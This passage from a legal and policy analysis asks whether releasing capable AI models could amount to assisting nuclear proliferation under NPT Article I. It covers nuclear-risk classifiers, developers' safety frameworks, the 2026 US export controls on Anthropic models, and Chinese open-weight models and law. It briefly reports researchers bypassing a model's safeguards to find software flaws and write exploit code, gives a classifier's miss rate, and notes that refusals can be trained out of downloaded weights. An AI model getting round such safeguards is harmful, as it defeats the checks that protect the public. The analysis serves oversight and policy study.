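The classifier analyzes the text of a conversation and does not identify the user, although Axios described it as able to tell a scientist asking about reactors from "a spy". This is a particular weakness under Article I because a government's weapons engineers need a great deal of ordinary help with software, materials and machinery. A classifier trained to detect talk of nuclear weapons would probably not flag those questions.

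The figures measure how well the classifier recognises a type of conversation, so they don't measure uplift either. A classifier's accuracy doesn't indicate how much useful knowledge about weapons the model has.

### What developers publish about nuclear risk

Anthropic's system cards have become less informative on the subject. The late-2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. By May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 named only chemical and biological weapons in its summary of the weapons risks assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, has headings for chemical and biological tests but none for nuclear ones. A missing heading does not prove that nobody ran the tests, particularly when the testers are government officials with security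 clearances.

The September card shows what a useful public finding might look like. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. No developer appears to have published a similar judgement about a state nuclear weapons programme, although the disagreement there is about whether AI can replace rare experts.

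OpenAI has published somewhat more detail about its testing. In early 2025 it reported how its models answered nuclear engineering questions drawn from unclassified sources, and warned that it could draw only limited conclusions without classified information. In April 2025 it revised its safety framework, the policy that lists the dangers it tests for before a release. It kept biological and chemical weapons among the risks it tracks, but moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research.

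Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 sets a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Knowing that a model is below that threshold therefore tells us little about its nuclear abilities in particular. Meta's framework of February 2025 covers chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear ones.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report also has a section on biological and chemical weapons but no equivalent for nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) suggest that AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less because progress seems to require nuclear expertise and access to secrets. That explanation is plausible, but it means the lack of published evidence is a poor guide to the size of the risk.

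The industry deliberately avoided the question in its own research. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up, held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna research centre where Case Lackner works. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026), published in January, explains that the participants avoided needing classified information by concentrating on matters "upstream from weapons development". They discussed whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear plant.

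The experts thought the greatest danger was that a model could collect scattered public information about a plant, such as licensing papers and environmental reports, and use it to find weak points. This concern mostly falls outside Article I, because helping a thief would count as helping a state only if the thief worked for one.

The federal government's newest tests measure a model's ability to hack computers, so they do not fill the gap. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the administration had settled the details of these voluntary tests for the most advanced American models.

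### Expertise or material

Allison and Herzog think that AI models could supply scarce know-how for producing nuclear material as well as for designing weapons. They argue that nobody would build an AI product specifically for weapons engineers, because hardly anyone would buy it. But companies compete to make general models better at mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning, all of which weapons engineers need. A model sold for automating spreadsheets therefore "inherits latent competence" in weapons problems, whether or not anyone intended it.

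They address the objection that states struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes. They argue that commercial AI is so widespread that most states already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the army's drone operations. This is a good example of civilian skill being put to military use, but the hobbyists could already buy drones, while a physicist with a very good AI model would still have no enriched uranium.

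Their simulation adds less than its precise results suggest. It estimates how many secret attempts to build a bomb would go undetected over ten years:

| Assumed AI progress | Detection improves as in recent decades | Large early investment in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off | 0.17 | Close to 0 |
| Continues steadily | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Doubles every seven months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Allison and Herzog assume that the chance of a new attempt is 5% a year, or 0.5 attempts in ten years, and that inspectors or spies always have at least a 10% chance of discovering one. So no figure in the table could exceed 0.45, even if AI removed every technical difficulty. When they let the number of attempts rise up to fourfold as detection falls behind, the worst case rises to 1.44. They also say that raising the minimum chance of discovery from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but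 under their own formula the risk would fall by only about 6%. The simulation is still a reasonable argument for investing in detection early.

Heidy Khlaaf, however, doubts that a filter would have much to stop. She has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry. In an interview for *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025), she called Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a bomb a magic trick and "security theater". AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* summarises her reasoning: a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets, a classifier to stop it from revealing them has no purpose.

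Khlaaf is right that a company can get credit for blocking something its model could never have done, and outsiders can't check while the results are secret. But her argument assumes that only secrets are dangerous, whereas Judge Warren thought in 1979 that a well-chosen set of public facts could be dangerous too. Models also no longer just repeat what they read. In 2025, Allison and Herzog could already cite new proofs and chemical reaction mechanisms that AI had produced.

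History offers better support for the sceptics. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from open literature, and within three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed one on paper from public sources. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work. If an undergraduate could get that far, the lack of a basic design can hardly be what has kept most countries from getting the bomb. But nobody built Phillips's device, and a paper design leaves many engineering problems unsolved.

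An undergraduate could not get the nuclear material. Case Lackner and Kara think that a non-state group might manage to build a crude device with already public information, which makes access to nuclear material the main obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum also names material, rather than dangerous knowledge, as the "principal bottleneck" for a malicious actor. The two findings are not independent, because the forum funded the workshops behind both publications.

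The argument about material is convincing for terrorists, who would have to steal the material. A government can make its own, but it needs money, industry and skilled people to solve a long series of engineering problems. A model that helped with those problems would help the country past the bottleneck. The country would still need large plants and years of work, and the plants would not be much easier to hide from satellites.

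The argument hardly applies to India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which already have nuclear material and weapons. They still count as non-nuclear-weapon states under Article I, and their engineers could apply advice on better warheads immediately. But these states also have experienced designers, so a model would have to be very good to add much.

Uplift is probably lowest for a group with no nuclear material, and could be greatest for a state with an industrial base but too few specialists. This is a judgement about plausibility, since no public evidence shows that any model has significantly helped a state's weapons programme, and the people best placed to measure the risk work in secret.

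### The five questions for a filtered hosted model

| Question | A hosted model with a nuclear filter |
|---|---|
| Whose act was it? | The release is the company's act, while testing the model and advising on the filter are the state's own acts |
| Was it help? | Unknown, because the relevant test results are secret |
| Did it reach a non-nuclear-weapon state? | Only if someone working for that state used it |
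| Did it serve making or acquiring a weapon? | No known use |
| What did the state know? | Probably something about the model's abilities, with no public sign that it knew of a user in a weapons programme |

The NNSA's involvement does not make the release an act of the United States. Advising a company on its safeguards is not the same as instructing it to publish a model, and Anthropic was already selling Claude before the agency became involved. However, a state organ did write and share the indicator list, and anyone who obtained it would learn which questions the agency thinks are important. In 2002, international inspectors removed material from Iraq's declaration out of a similar concern that it could serve as a "shopping list". The NNSA seems to have considered this risk when it decided how much to include in the version it could share. Anthropic has said it will share its approach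 with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, so more people may eventually see parts of the list.

Whether a hosted model's help reaches a state is partly a question of evidence. An engineer at an Indian weapons laboratory could open an account and use it for work, and the help would then reach India. Anthropic would have records of the conversations until it deleted them. An accuser could not see those records, but the American government might be able to demand them.

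### Is a test a sign of care or a source of knowledge?

Most people would want a government to take the precaution of testing a model, but another country might later hold the findings against it. If the NNSA found that Claude could solve a real weapons problem, the United States could not easily claim to be unaware of it, because the NNSA is a state organ.

That knowledge would still not satisfy the knowledge-based reading of "assist". A red-team report shows what the model can do for an expert in Washington or Livermore, but not who is using it in another country. Similarly, a supplier can know that a machine tool can make centrifuge parts without knowing that a centrifuge laboratory has ordered one.

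The classifier's miss rate does not show that the government knowingly helps a foreign weapons programme. The government knows that about one harmful prompt in 20 got past the classifier in testing, so it can be practically certain that some will get through if there are enough such conversations. But most people who ask an AI model alarming questions about nuclear weapons do not work for a foreign weapons programme, and nobody can infer from the miss rate that even one of them does. Customs officers also know that they miss some smuggled goods, and that does not make their government a knowing supplier of those goods.

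The government's response to bad results therefore matters more than whether it tests. If the NNSA found that a model gives real help and the company added a filter that works reasonably well, the United States could cite the test and the filter as evidence that it never meant to assist anyone and had reason to expect little help to get through. If the agency got the same results and the government did nothing, the test report would be an accuser's best evidence. The case against the United States would be stronger still if officials then encouraged the company to sell the model in a country with a known weapons programme.

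Testing gives a government less legal protection than it may seem to. Article I contains no duty of due diligence, so a government cannot defend itself by showing that it met one. Under the strict reading, its care would be irrelevant, and it could argue only that the release was a private act or had helped nobody.

A government's lawyers would be giving poor advice if they recommended against testing at all for this reason, because deliberate ignorance could count as knowledge and the dangers are already public. Zhang and Henderson quote Anthropic's statement of October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks it had warned of a year before. A government that stopped testing after its own experts and a leading developer had warned of these dangers would have trouble presenting its ignorance as innocent.

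In early 2026 the American government put the arrangement in doubt, for reasons that had little to do with proliferation. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 27 February the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to AP (*Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson then told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The Pentagon was still defending its blacklist in September (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

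An order to stop using Claude does not necessarily prevent officials from testing it, and neither side appears to have announced whether the nuclear tests continued. If the tests ended because of a dispute over military contracts, it would be hard to argue that the government was deliberately ignoring proliferation. But it would still have lost its main source of information on the subject, and its last classified results would cover only older, less capable versions of Claude.

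## The US order to withdraw two Anthropic models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The department used compulsion, whereas the NNSA acted as Anthropic's adviser in testing Claude. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangements that have since developed in Washington a de facto licensing system. If the United States now decides which models its companies may release, it will find it harder to tell other countries that a release is a purely private matter.

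### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic, forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government had not ordered a withdrawal, and Americans could lawfully have gone on using both models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

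The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow bypass. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

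On 26 June Lutnick let certain partners use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, he wrote of them, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place." Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested it. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Lutnick announced that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

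### The stated reasons did not include nuclear weapons

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence if goods or technology might reach foreign military intelligence services. Lutnick feared that such services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported in an article carried by News Times (2026) that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

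Neither ground concerns nuclear weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written before the letter's contents became known, explains that the department may privately tell a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has used this power fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Lutnick apparently did not invoke it against Anthropic.

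Even the feared diversion would mostly have fallen outside Article I. China and Russia are nuclear-weapon states, so the assistance clause does not cover help to either of them. The military-intelligence regulation also applies to Iran and North Korea, which the clause does cover, but the concern was hacking and spying, not nuclear weapons. The order is therefore no precedent for treating a model release as a nuclear proliferation problem. It matters for Article I because of the power that the government used.

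That power is open to challenge. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his legal authority and his evidence, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, could do the same things.

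One of their questions was whether the department had consulted other agencies, as they believed the Act required. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. On Kessler's account, the Commerce Department could stop a model and later let it return without being legally required to consult the government's nuclear weapons specialists, who work for the Energy Department.

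### Review before release

President Trump had taken a much softer approach ten days before the order to Anthropic. In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he told officials to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

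The executive order mentions neither nuclear weapons nor the Energy Department. It also disclaims any mandatory licensing, which Trump could not lawfully have created without a statute, according to a second article in Just Security. Voluntary review predated the order. By May, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had all agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine models before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

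On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Sam Altman, its chief executive, reportedly told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but the request must have been hard to turn down because a competitor had just lost its best products for two weeks.

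The White House finished its voluntary framework in August and declined to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that only participating companies would know the details. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Conner asks whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would matter for Article I, because officials who decide which governments may have a model are choosing its recipients.

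On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its message to the companies as "police yourselves". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats among the risks to monitor, but doesn't mention nuclear ones.

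The accord could even leave the government knowing less than it would under official review, because the auditors report to the company's board and the government learns what they find only if somebody passes it on.

### Does the power to stop a release make it the state's?

An accuser could argue that a state takes part in a model's release if it examines the model and allows the release when it could have blocked it.

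As an argument about attribution, this fails, because the power to prohibit something is not instruction, direction or control. Governments can stop almost anything in their territory by changing the law, so if that power were enough, nearly every private act would be attributable to the state. In June 2026 the government's only instruction to Anthropic was to keep the models away from foreigners, which is poor evidence that it directed their release.

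The government itself decided to let the models return, so an accuser could ask whether the United States assisted a weapons programme by approving Fable 5, regardless of the company's conduct. American lawyers would reply that Anthropic had needed no licence before 12 June, so lifting the controls only restored its ordinary freedom. That reply is reasonable, but Lutnick weakened it by announcing that officials had analysed and approved the model. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also tested and approved Fable 5 before its first release. If so, the problem began on 9 June, though one anonymous remark is weak evidence.

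When a government licenses a missile sale to a foreign army, the manufacturer is the seller, but the licence is an act of the state and specifies the buyer. Fable 5, by contrast, returned without any named recipients. The GPT-5.6 preview was closer to an arms licence, if officials did approve its customers one by one. If they had approved an institute they knew was working on another country's bomb, they would have chosen the recipient themselves. A short list of approved users makes a weapons programme much less likely to get the model, but it also makes the state's responsibility much clearer if one does.

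| Question | Fable 5 after its return on 1 July | The GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Whose act was it? | The company's, though the state lifted the controls | The company's, though officials reportedly approved the customers |
| Was it help? | Unknown for nuclear weapons | Unknown for nuclear weapons |
| Did it reach a non-nuclear-weapon state? | Only if someone working for one used it | Unlikely, with so few customers |
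| Did it serve making or acquiring a weapon? | No known use | No known use |
| What did the state know? | The results of its safeguard tests, but not who would use the model | The customers' identities, and something of the model's abilities |

The June letter also affects the third question in the table, because Lutnick treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. The United States would now look inconsistent if it argued that a model on an American server never reaches the foreign government whose engineers are using it. However, the treaty does not use the word "export", and American export law does not control the treaty's meaning.

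A state's power to stop a release matters more for due diligence. In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre, the International Court of Justice measured Serbia's duty to prevent genocide partly by its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it. A state that can cut off a model within hours has considerable influence over the company that runs it. But Article I imposes no duty of prevention, so this influence matters only where another rule imposes one.

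The most likely such rule is Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control materials and technology that could be used to design or make nuclear weapons. The resolution defines these partly by whether they appear on national control lists. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could add AI models of a specified capability to its own list. That would strengthen the case that the resolution obliges the United States to control those models, if they could help with weapon design.

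Under Article I itself, the power to stop a release matters only if a government knows that a weapons programme is using the model and deliberately lets the help continue. Before June the United States might have denied that it could intervene. That would now be hard to deny, especially over nuclear weapons, where it could also use the Atomic Energy Act and the licensing power that Lutnick left unused. If American intelligence learned that Pakistan's warhead designers had a Claude account and the government left it open, the government would be choosing to let the help continue.

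None of this helps much once a company has published a model's weights, because the company no longer controls them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that the Supreme Court's rulings have left the US government only a narrow path to regulating these models, so it may also have trouble acting before a model's weights are published.

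### Would this punish governments for looking?

Suppose two nuclear-weapon states have similar AI companies. One government examines every advanced model before release, and the other leaves its companies alone. If a model from each country later turns up in a foreign weapons laboratory, the careful government seems easier to accuse, because it has test reports and letters of approval. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a government against reviewing models, which would make everyone less safe.

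The objection is weak on the question of power, because a government does not gain the power to stop its companies by reviewing their work. The careless government could also have passed a law or issued an order. Similarly, the United States had the same statutes on 11 June as on 12 June.

The argument has more force on knowledge, because a government that reviews a model learns what it can do. But, as with the NNSA's tests of Claude, the government does not thereby learn that a weapons programme is using the model. It would usually learn that from its spies or the company's account records, and not having tested the model would then hardly excuse it. The real penalty falls, deservedly, on a government that finds serious nuclear uplift, learns that a weapons programme is a customer, and approves the release anyway.

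Formal approval carries some extra risk, because a government that announces its approval of a model gives an accuser more to quote than one that tests the model and raises no objection. Officials may respond by testing quietly and never putting a decision in writing, which would make the reviews harder for others to trust. The American framework already has this defect because it is unpublished. The United States could not cite it to show other governments that it had taken care over nuclear risks.

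### Models trained on the government's own archives

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, uses the government's scientific data to train AI models for research. The department also owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, whose classified archives hold the results of more than a thousand nuclear tests and decades of design work. If it trained a model on those archives, the model would not be private, because the department is an organ of the state, and no one could plausibly argue that the model contained only published information.

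The department has strong reasons to keep such a model secret, and publishing the Restricted Data in it would be a crime under American law. The United States would be more likely to breach Article I by sharing the model. Giving Indian weapons scientists access to it, for instance, would be an especially clear breach. If foreign spies stole the weights, the United States would have assisted their government only on the strict reading, and even then its lawyers could argue that having the weights stolen does not count as assistance.

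The mission's partnerships with private AI companies create a less obvious risk. Developers often train one model on another's answers. If officials let a company train its model on the answers of one that had learned from the weapons archives, some of the government's design knowledge could end up in a commercial product. The state would then have supplied the dangerous part of that product, even though the company released it.

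## China's downloadable models and Chinese secrecy law

The United States could force two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 because Anthropic ran them on its own servers. China's government has no such power over models whose weights are already public. In early November 2026, Moonshot AI, a private company in Beijing, put the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Anyone with enough computing power can now run it without Moonshot knowing.

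### A lag of a few months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the count goes up by one each day until a better open-weight model appears. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025, was 130 days behind at its release. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

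Other measures give different results. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points at its launch, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both on 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Scores on public tests may therefore overstate the open models' abilities.

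Moonshot's main Chinese rivals are also working at this scale. According to the investor Tunguz, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, in July 2026, and DeepSeek was then about to take its V4 model out of preview.

None of these tests measures nuclear engineering, so the lag in weapons work may be much larger or smaller than the general lag of three months. But a nuclear weapons programme takes years, and a government can easily wait a few months. If a closed American model ever gives real help with a weapons problem, a downloadable model of similar general ability will probably follow within a year. Its users could remove any filter, and there would be no account records. The filter on the American model would then only delay a government that was willing to wait.

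Allison and Herzog suggest that within a few years, open-source AI could make it possible to design a weapon by computer and enrich uranium secretly. They call this one plausible future and describe another in which AI greatly improves surveillance.

### What the developers publish about safeguards

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed data about hacking from the training material while keeping the model's general coding skills. It did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear to have made similar public statements about nuclear weapons.

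Foreign governments have not published nuclear assessments of the model either. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers British and American government testing of the previous version in July 2026, but that testing concerned hacking. Any nuclear results would probably have stayed secret, as they did for Claude.

People who download a model's published weights can train it to stop refusing requests, and as CFG's *Beyond the binary* points out, nobody can contain a model after its release.

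Removing data is a stronger safeguard because a user cannot unlock what the model never learned. The user would have to supply the missing material, which is hard for an amateur but much easier for a government with its own physicists and archives. Moonshot's approach would also be hard to copy in the nuclear field. A developer can delete papers on weapon design, but most of the physics, metallurgy and numerical methods that weapons engineers use are also taught in ordinary university courses.

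### Information in the public domain

A defender of open release could point to the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments include all five nuclear-weapon states. The Group's guidelines control technology as well as goods, and define technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use an item on its lists. The controls do not apply to basic scientific research or to information "in the public domain", which means technology or software made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright alone does not take information out of the public domain. A company can therefore send a published paper on centrifuges to anyone without an export licence.

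Published weights fit this definition fairly well, provided the licence lets people redistribute them. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute it. A licence that bans military use would not obviously affect whether the weights fit the definition, since it restricts how people use the model rather than who may have it.

It is less clear that the weights are "technology" at all. A general-purpose model is not specific information about centrifuges or anything else, so its release may fall outside the controls even without the exception. A model trained on unpublished centrifuge drawings would be different. The drawings would enter the public domain only when the model was uploaded, and the guidelines do not settle whether that first upload is itself a controlled transfer. If a first upload never counted as one, a company could avoid the controls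 on any drawing by publishing it before sending it to a customer.

A model might also produce something that nobody has published. Suppose an engineer in Pakistan downloads Kimi, asks it about a fault in a centrifuge and gets a new and correct solution. That solution isn't public, even though the weights are. Export controls barely apply to this case because they deal with transfers, and no technology crosses a border when the engineer's own computer produces the answer.

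Even if published weights fall squarely within the exception, that does not settle whether releasing them violates Article I. The guidelines are political commitments, and the main ones concern nuclear supplies for peaceful purposes. They don't list permitted and forbidden bomb designs, since no member would openly license the export of a bomb design. China has tried a similar argument before, when its negotiators pointed out that the ring magnets sold to Pakistan were not on the Group's trigger list.

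The defender's best argument is that the five nuclear-weapon states have treated public information as harmless for decades, which should count as later practice under the NPT. But practice settles a treaty's meaning only if it shows that the parties agree, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group includes only about a quarter of them. Its members were also deciding which items need export licenses, not interpreting Article I.

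The exception makes sense as a judgement about usefulness, because information that everyone already has gives a weapons programme little extra help. In most cases, therefore, Article I and the export rules lead to the same result. They differ when the publication itself provides the help. If publication were a complete defence, a government could lawfully give an ally a warhead design by posting it on a public website first. Likewise, putting the Iraqi papers online would itself have cleared the American government of any breach. Meeting the exception is therefore at most evidence that a release gave little help.

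### Chinese rules and inferred knowledge

The American born-secret doctrine may cover nuclear knowledge that a model works out from public sources. China has no equivalent doctrine, but several of its rules deal with related matters.

| Chinese rule | Status | Does it reach knowledge that a model infers from public sources? |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, revised 2024 | Binding | Usually not, because officials must first classify the matter |
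| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Yes, but only in services to the public in mainland China |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Guidance | It describes the danger, but mainly proposes removing sensitive data |
| Nuclear export regulations, 1997 | Binding | Only if the information counts as listed technology |
| Export Control Law, 2020 | Binding | Yes, if the exporter knows or should know of a possible weapons use |
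| Draft export catalogue, October 2026 | Draft | No, although it would cover models trained on key sensitive state data |

Article 2 of the State Secrets Law defines a state secret as a matter that affects national security and interests, that officials have classified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. A warhead calculation that a model derives from textbooks has not been through that procedure. If the same calculation is already in a classified file, a prosecutor could argue that the model's answer discloses that secret. But the law has no clause on independent discovery, and a developer without access to the file could hardly know that the calculations matched.

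The 2024 revision addresses synthesis by requiring government bodies and other organisations to protect data that become state secrets when someone gathers and links them. Judge Warren had a similar worry in 1979 about combining known concepts. The Chinese requirement suits a ministry that holds many separate records better than a company that trains a model on the public internet.

Chinese criminal law reaches further, punishing people who illegally supply state secrets or "intelligence" to recipients outside China. A 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court defines intelligence to include matters of national security that are not yet public. An unpublished weapon design could meet that definition even if no official had classified it. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer supplied it deliberately, which would be very difficult if the model first produced the design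 years after its release, in a conversation on a foreign computer.

**AI services.** China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, forbid content that endangers national security, whether the model memorised it or inferred it. They apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exclude developers who offer no such service. A company that runs a chatbot in Beijing must therefore control the chatbot's answers, but the measures do not cover a foreign user's private copy of the same model. The accompanying national standard, in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks to test for. Most concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights, and none is specifically about nuclear weapons.

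The most direct Chinese statement on nuclear knowledge is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. A standards committee and a computer emergency centre issued it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. The framework lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk. It explains that training data may include "foundational knowledge" about such weapons, and that some models can also look up documents while answering. It warns that extremists or terrorists could use these abilities to acquire know-how and even to design and make weapons (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*).

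This describes the problem well, since a model may need only basic knowledge and some well-chosen documents to be dangerous, but the proposed remedy is narrower. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a recommendation to exclude "sensitive" data on these weapons from training. The first version of the framework gave the same advice in 2024, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). If developers follow it, a model should not memorise sensitive documents, but it could still reason from basic physics. The framework also warns that open models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions. In response, it calls for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

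Sheehan and Singer also stress that the framework is not binding, though they expect parts of it to become technical standards fairly quickly. The committee, TC260, has since replaced it with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), whose preface emphasizes automated cyberattacks and models that improve themselves. The new version is still guidance, so a developer would not break the law merely by ignoring it.

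China issued its nuclear export regulations in September 1997, the year after the dispute over the magnets. They allow only government-designated companies to export listed nuclear materials, equipment and related technology. The regulations resemble the assurance that the American delegation gave Egypt in 1968 and have the same weakness, because a private AI company does not export listed nuclear technology merely by publishing a general-purpose model.

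The Export Control Law of 2020 contains a more useful power. If an exporter knows, should know or has been told by officials that someone may use an item to develop or make weapons of mass destruction, it needs a licence even if the item is unlisted. The test concerns the likely use, so it doesn't matter whether a model copied its knowledge or inferred it. The rule would suit a hosted service well, because Moonshot would have to stop and apply for a licence if it learned that a foreign weapons laboratory was paying for access. When Moonshot publishes weights, it has no particular customer to consider, but officials could still warn it beforehand that a release needed a licence.

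In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed to add 23 AI technologies to a separate export catalogue. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). That ban would presumably cover a model trained on China's weapons archives, but it would not cover one that reached the same results from public physics.

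The draft would not control technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, according to a ministry spokesperson quoted in *Commerce Ministry Explains Revision of the Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Companies that want to open-source a controlled AI technology would get an automatic licence. The draft thus distinguishes between first publication, which might need a formality, and everything that happens to the technology afterwards, a distinction the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines leave unclear.

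The spokesperson also said that offering a restricted model to foreign users through an app or a programming interface would not count as exporting its technology. The American commerce secretary took almost the opposite view in June, when he treated a foreigner's use of Claude Fable 5 as an export. Neither position binds anyone under Article I, but the disagreement would make it hard for an accuser to claim that governments agree on whether a hosted model "reaches" another country.

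### An open release under state supervision

Suppose a private Chinese company publishes the weights of a very capable model after the usual dealings with its regulators, and engineers in a foreign weapons programme download them.

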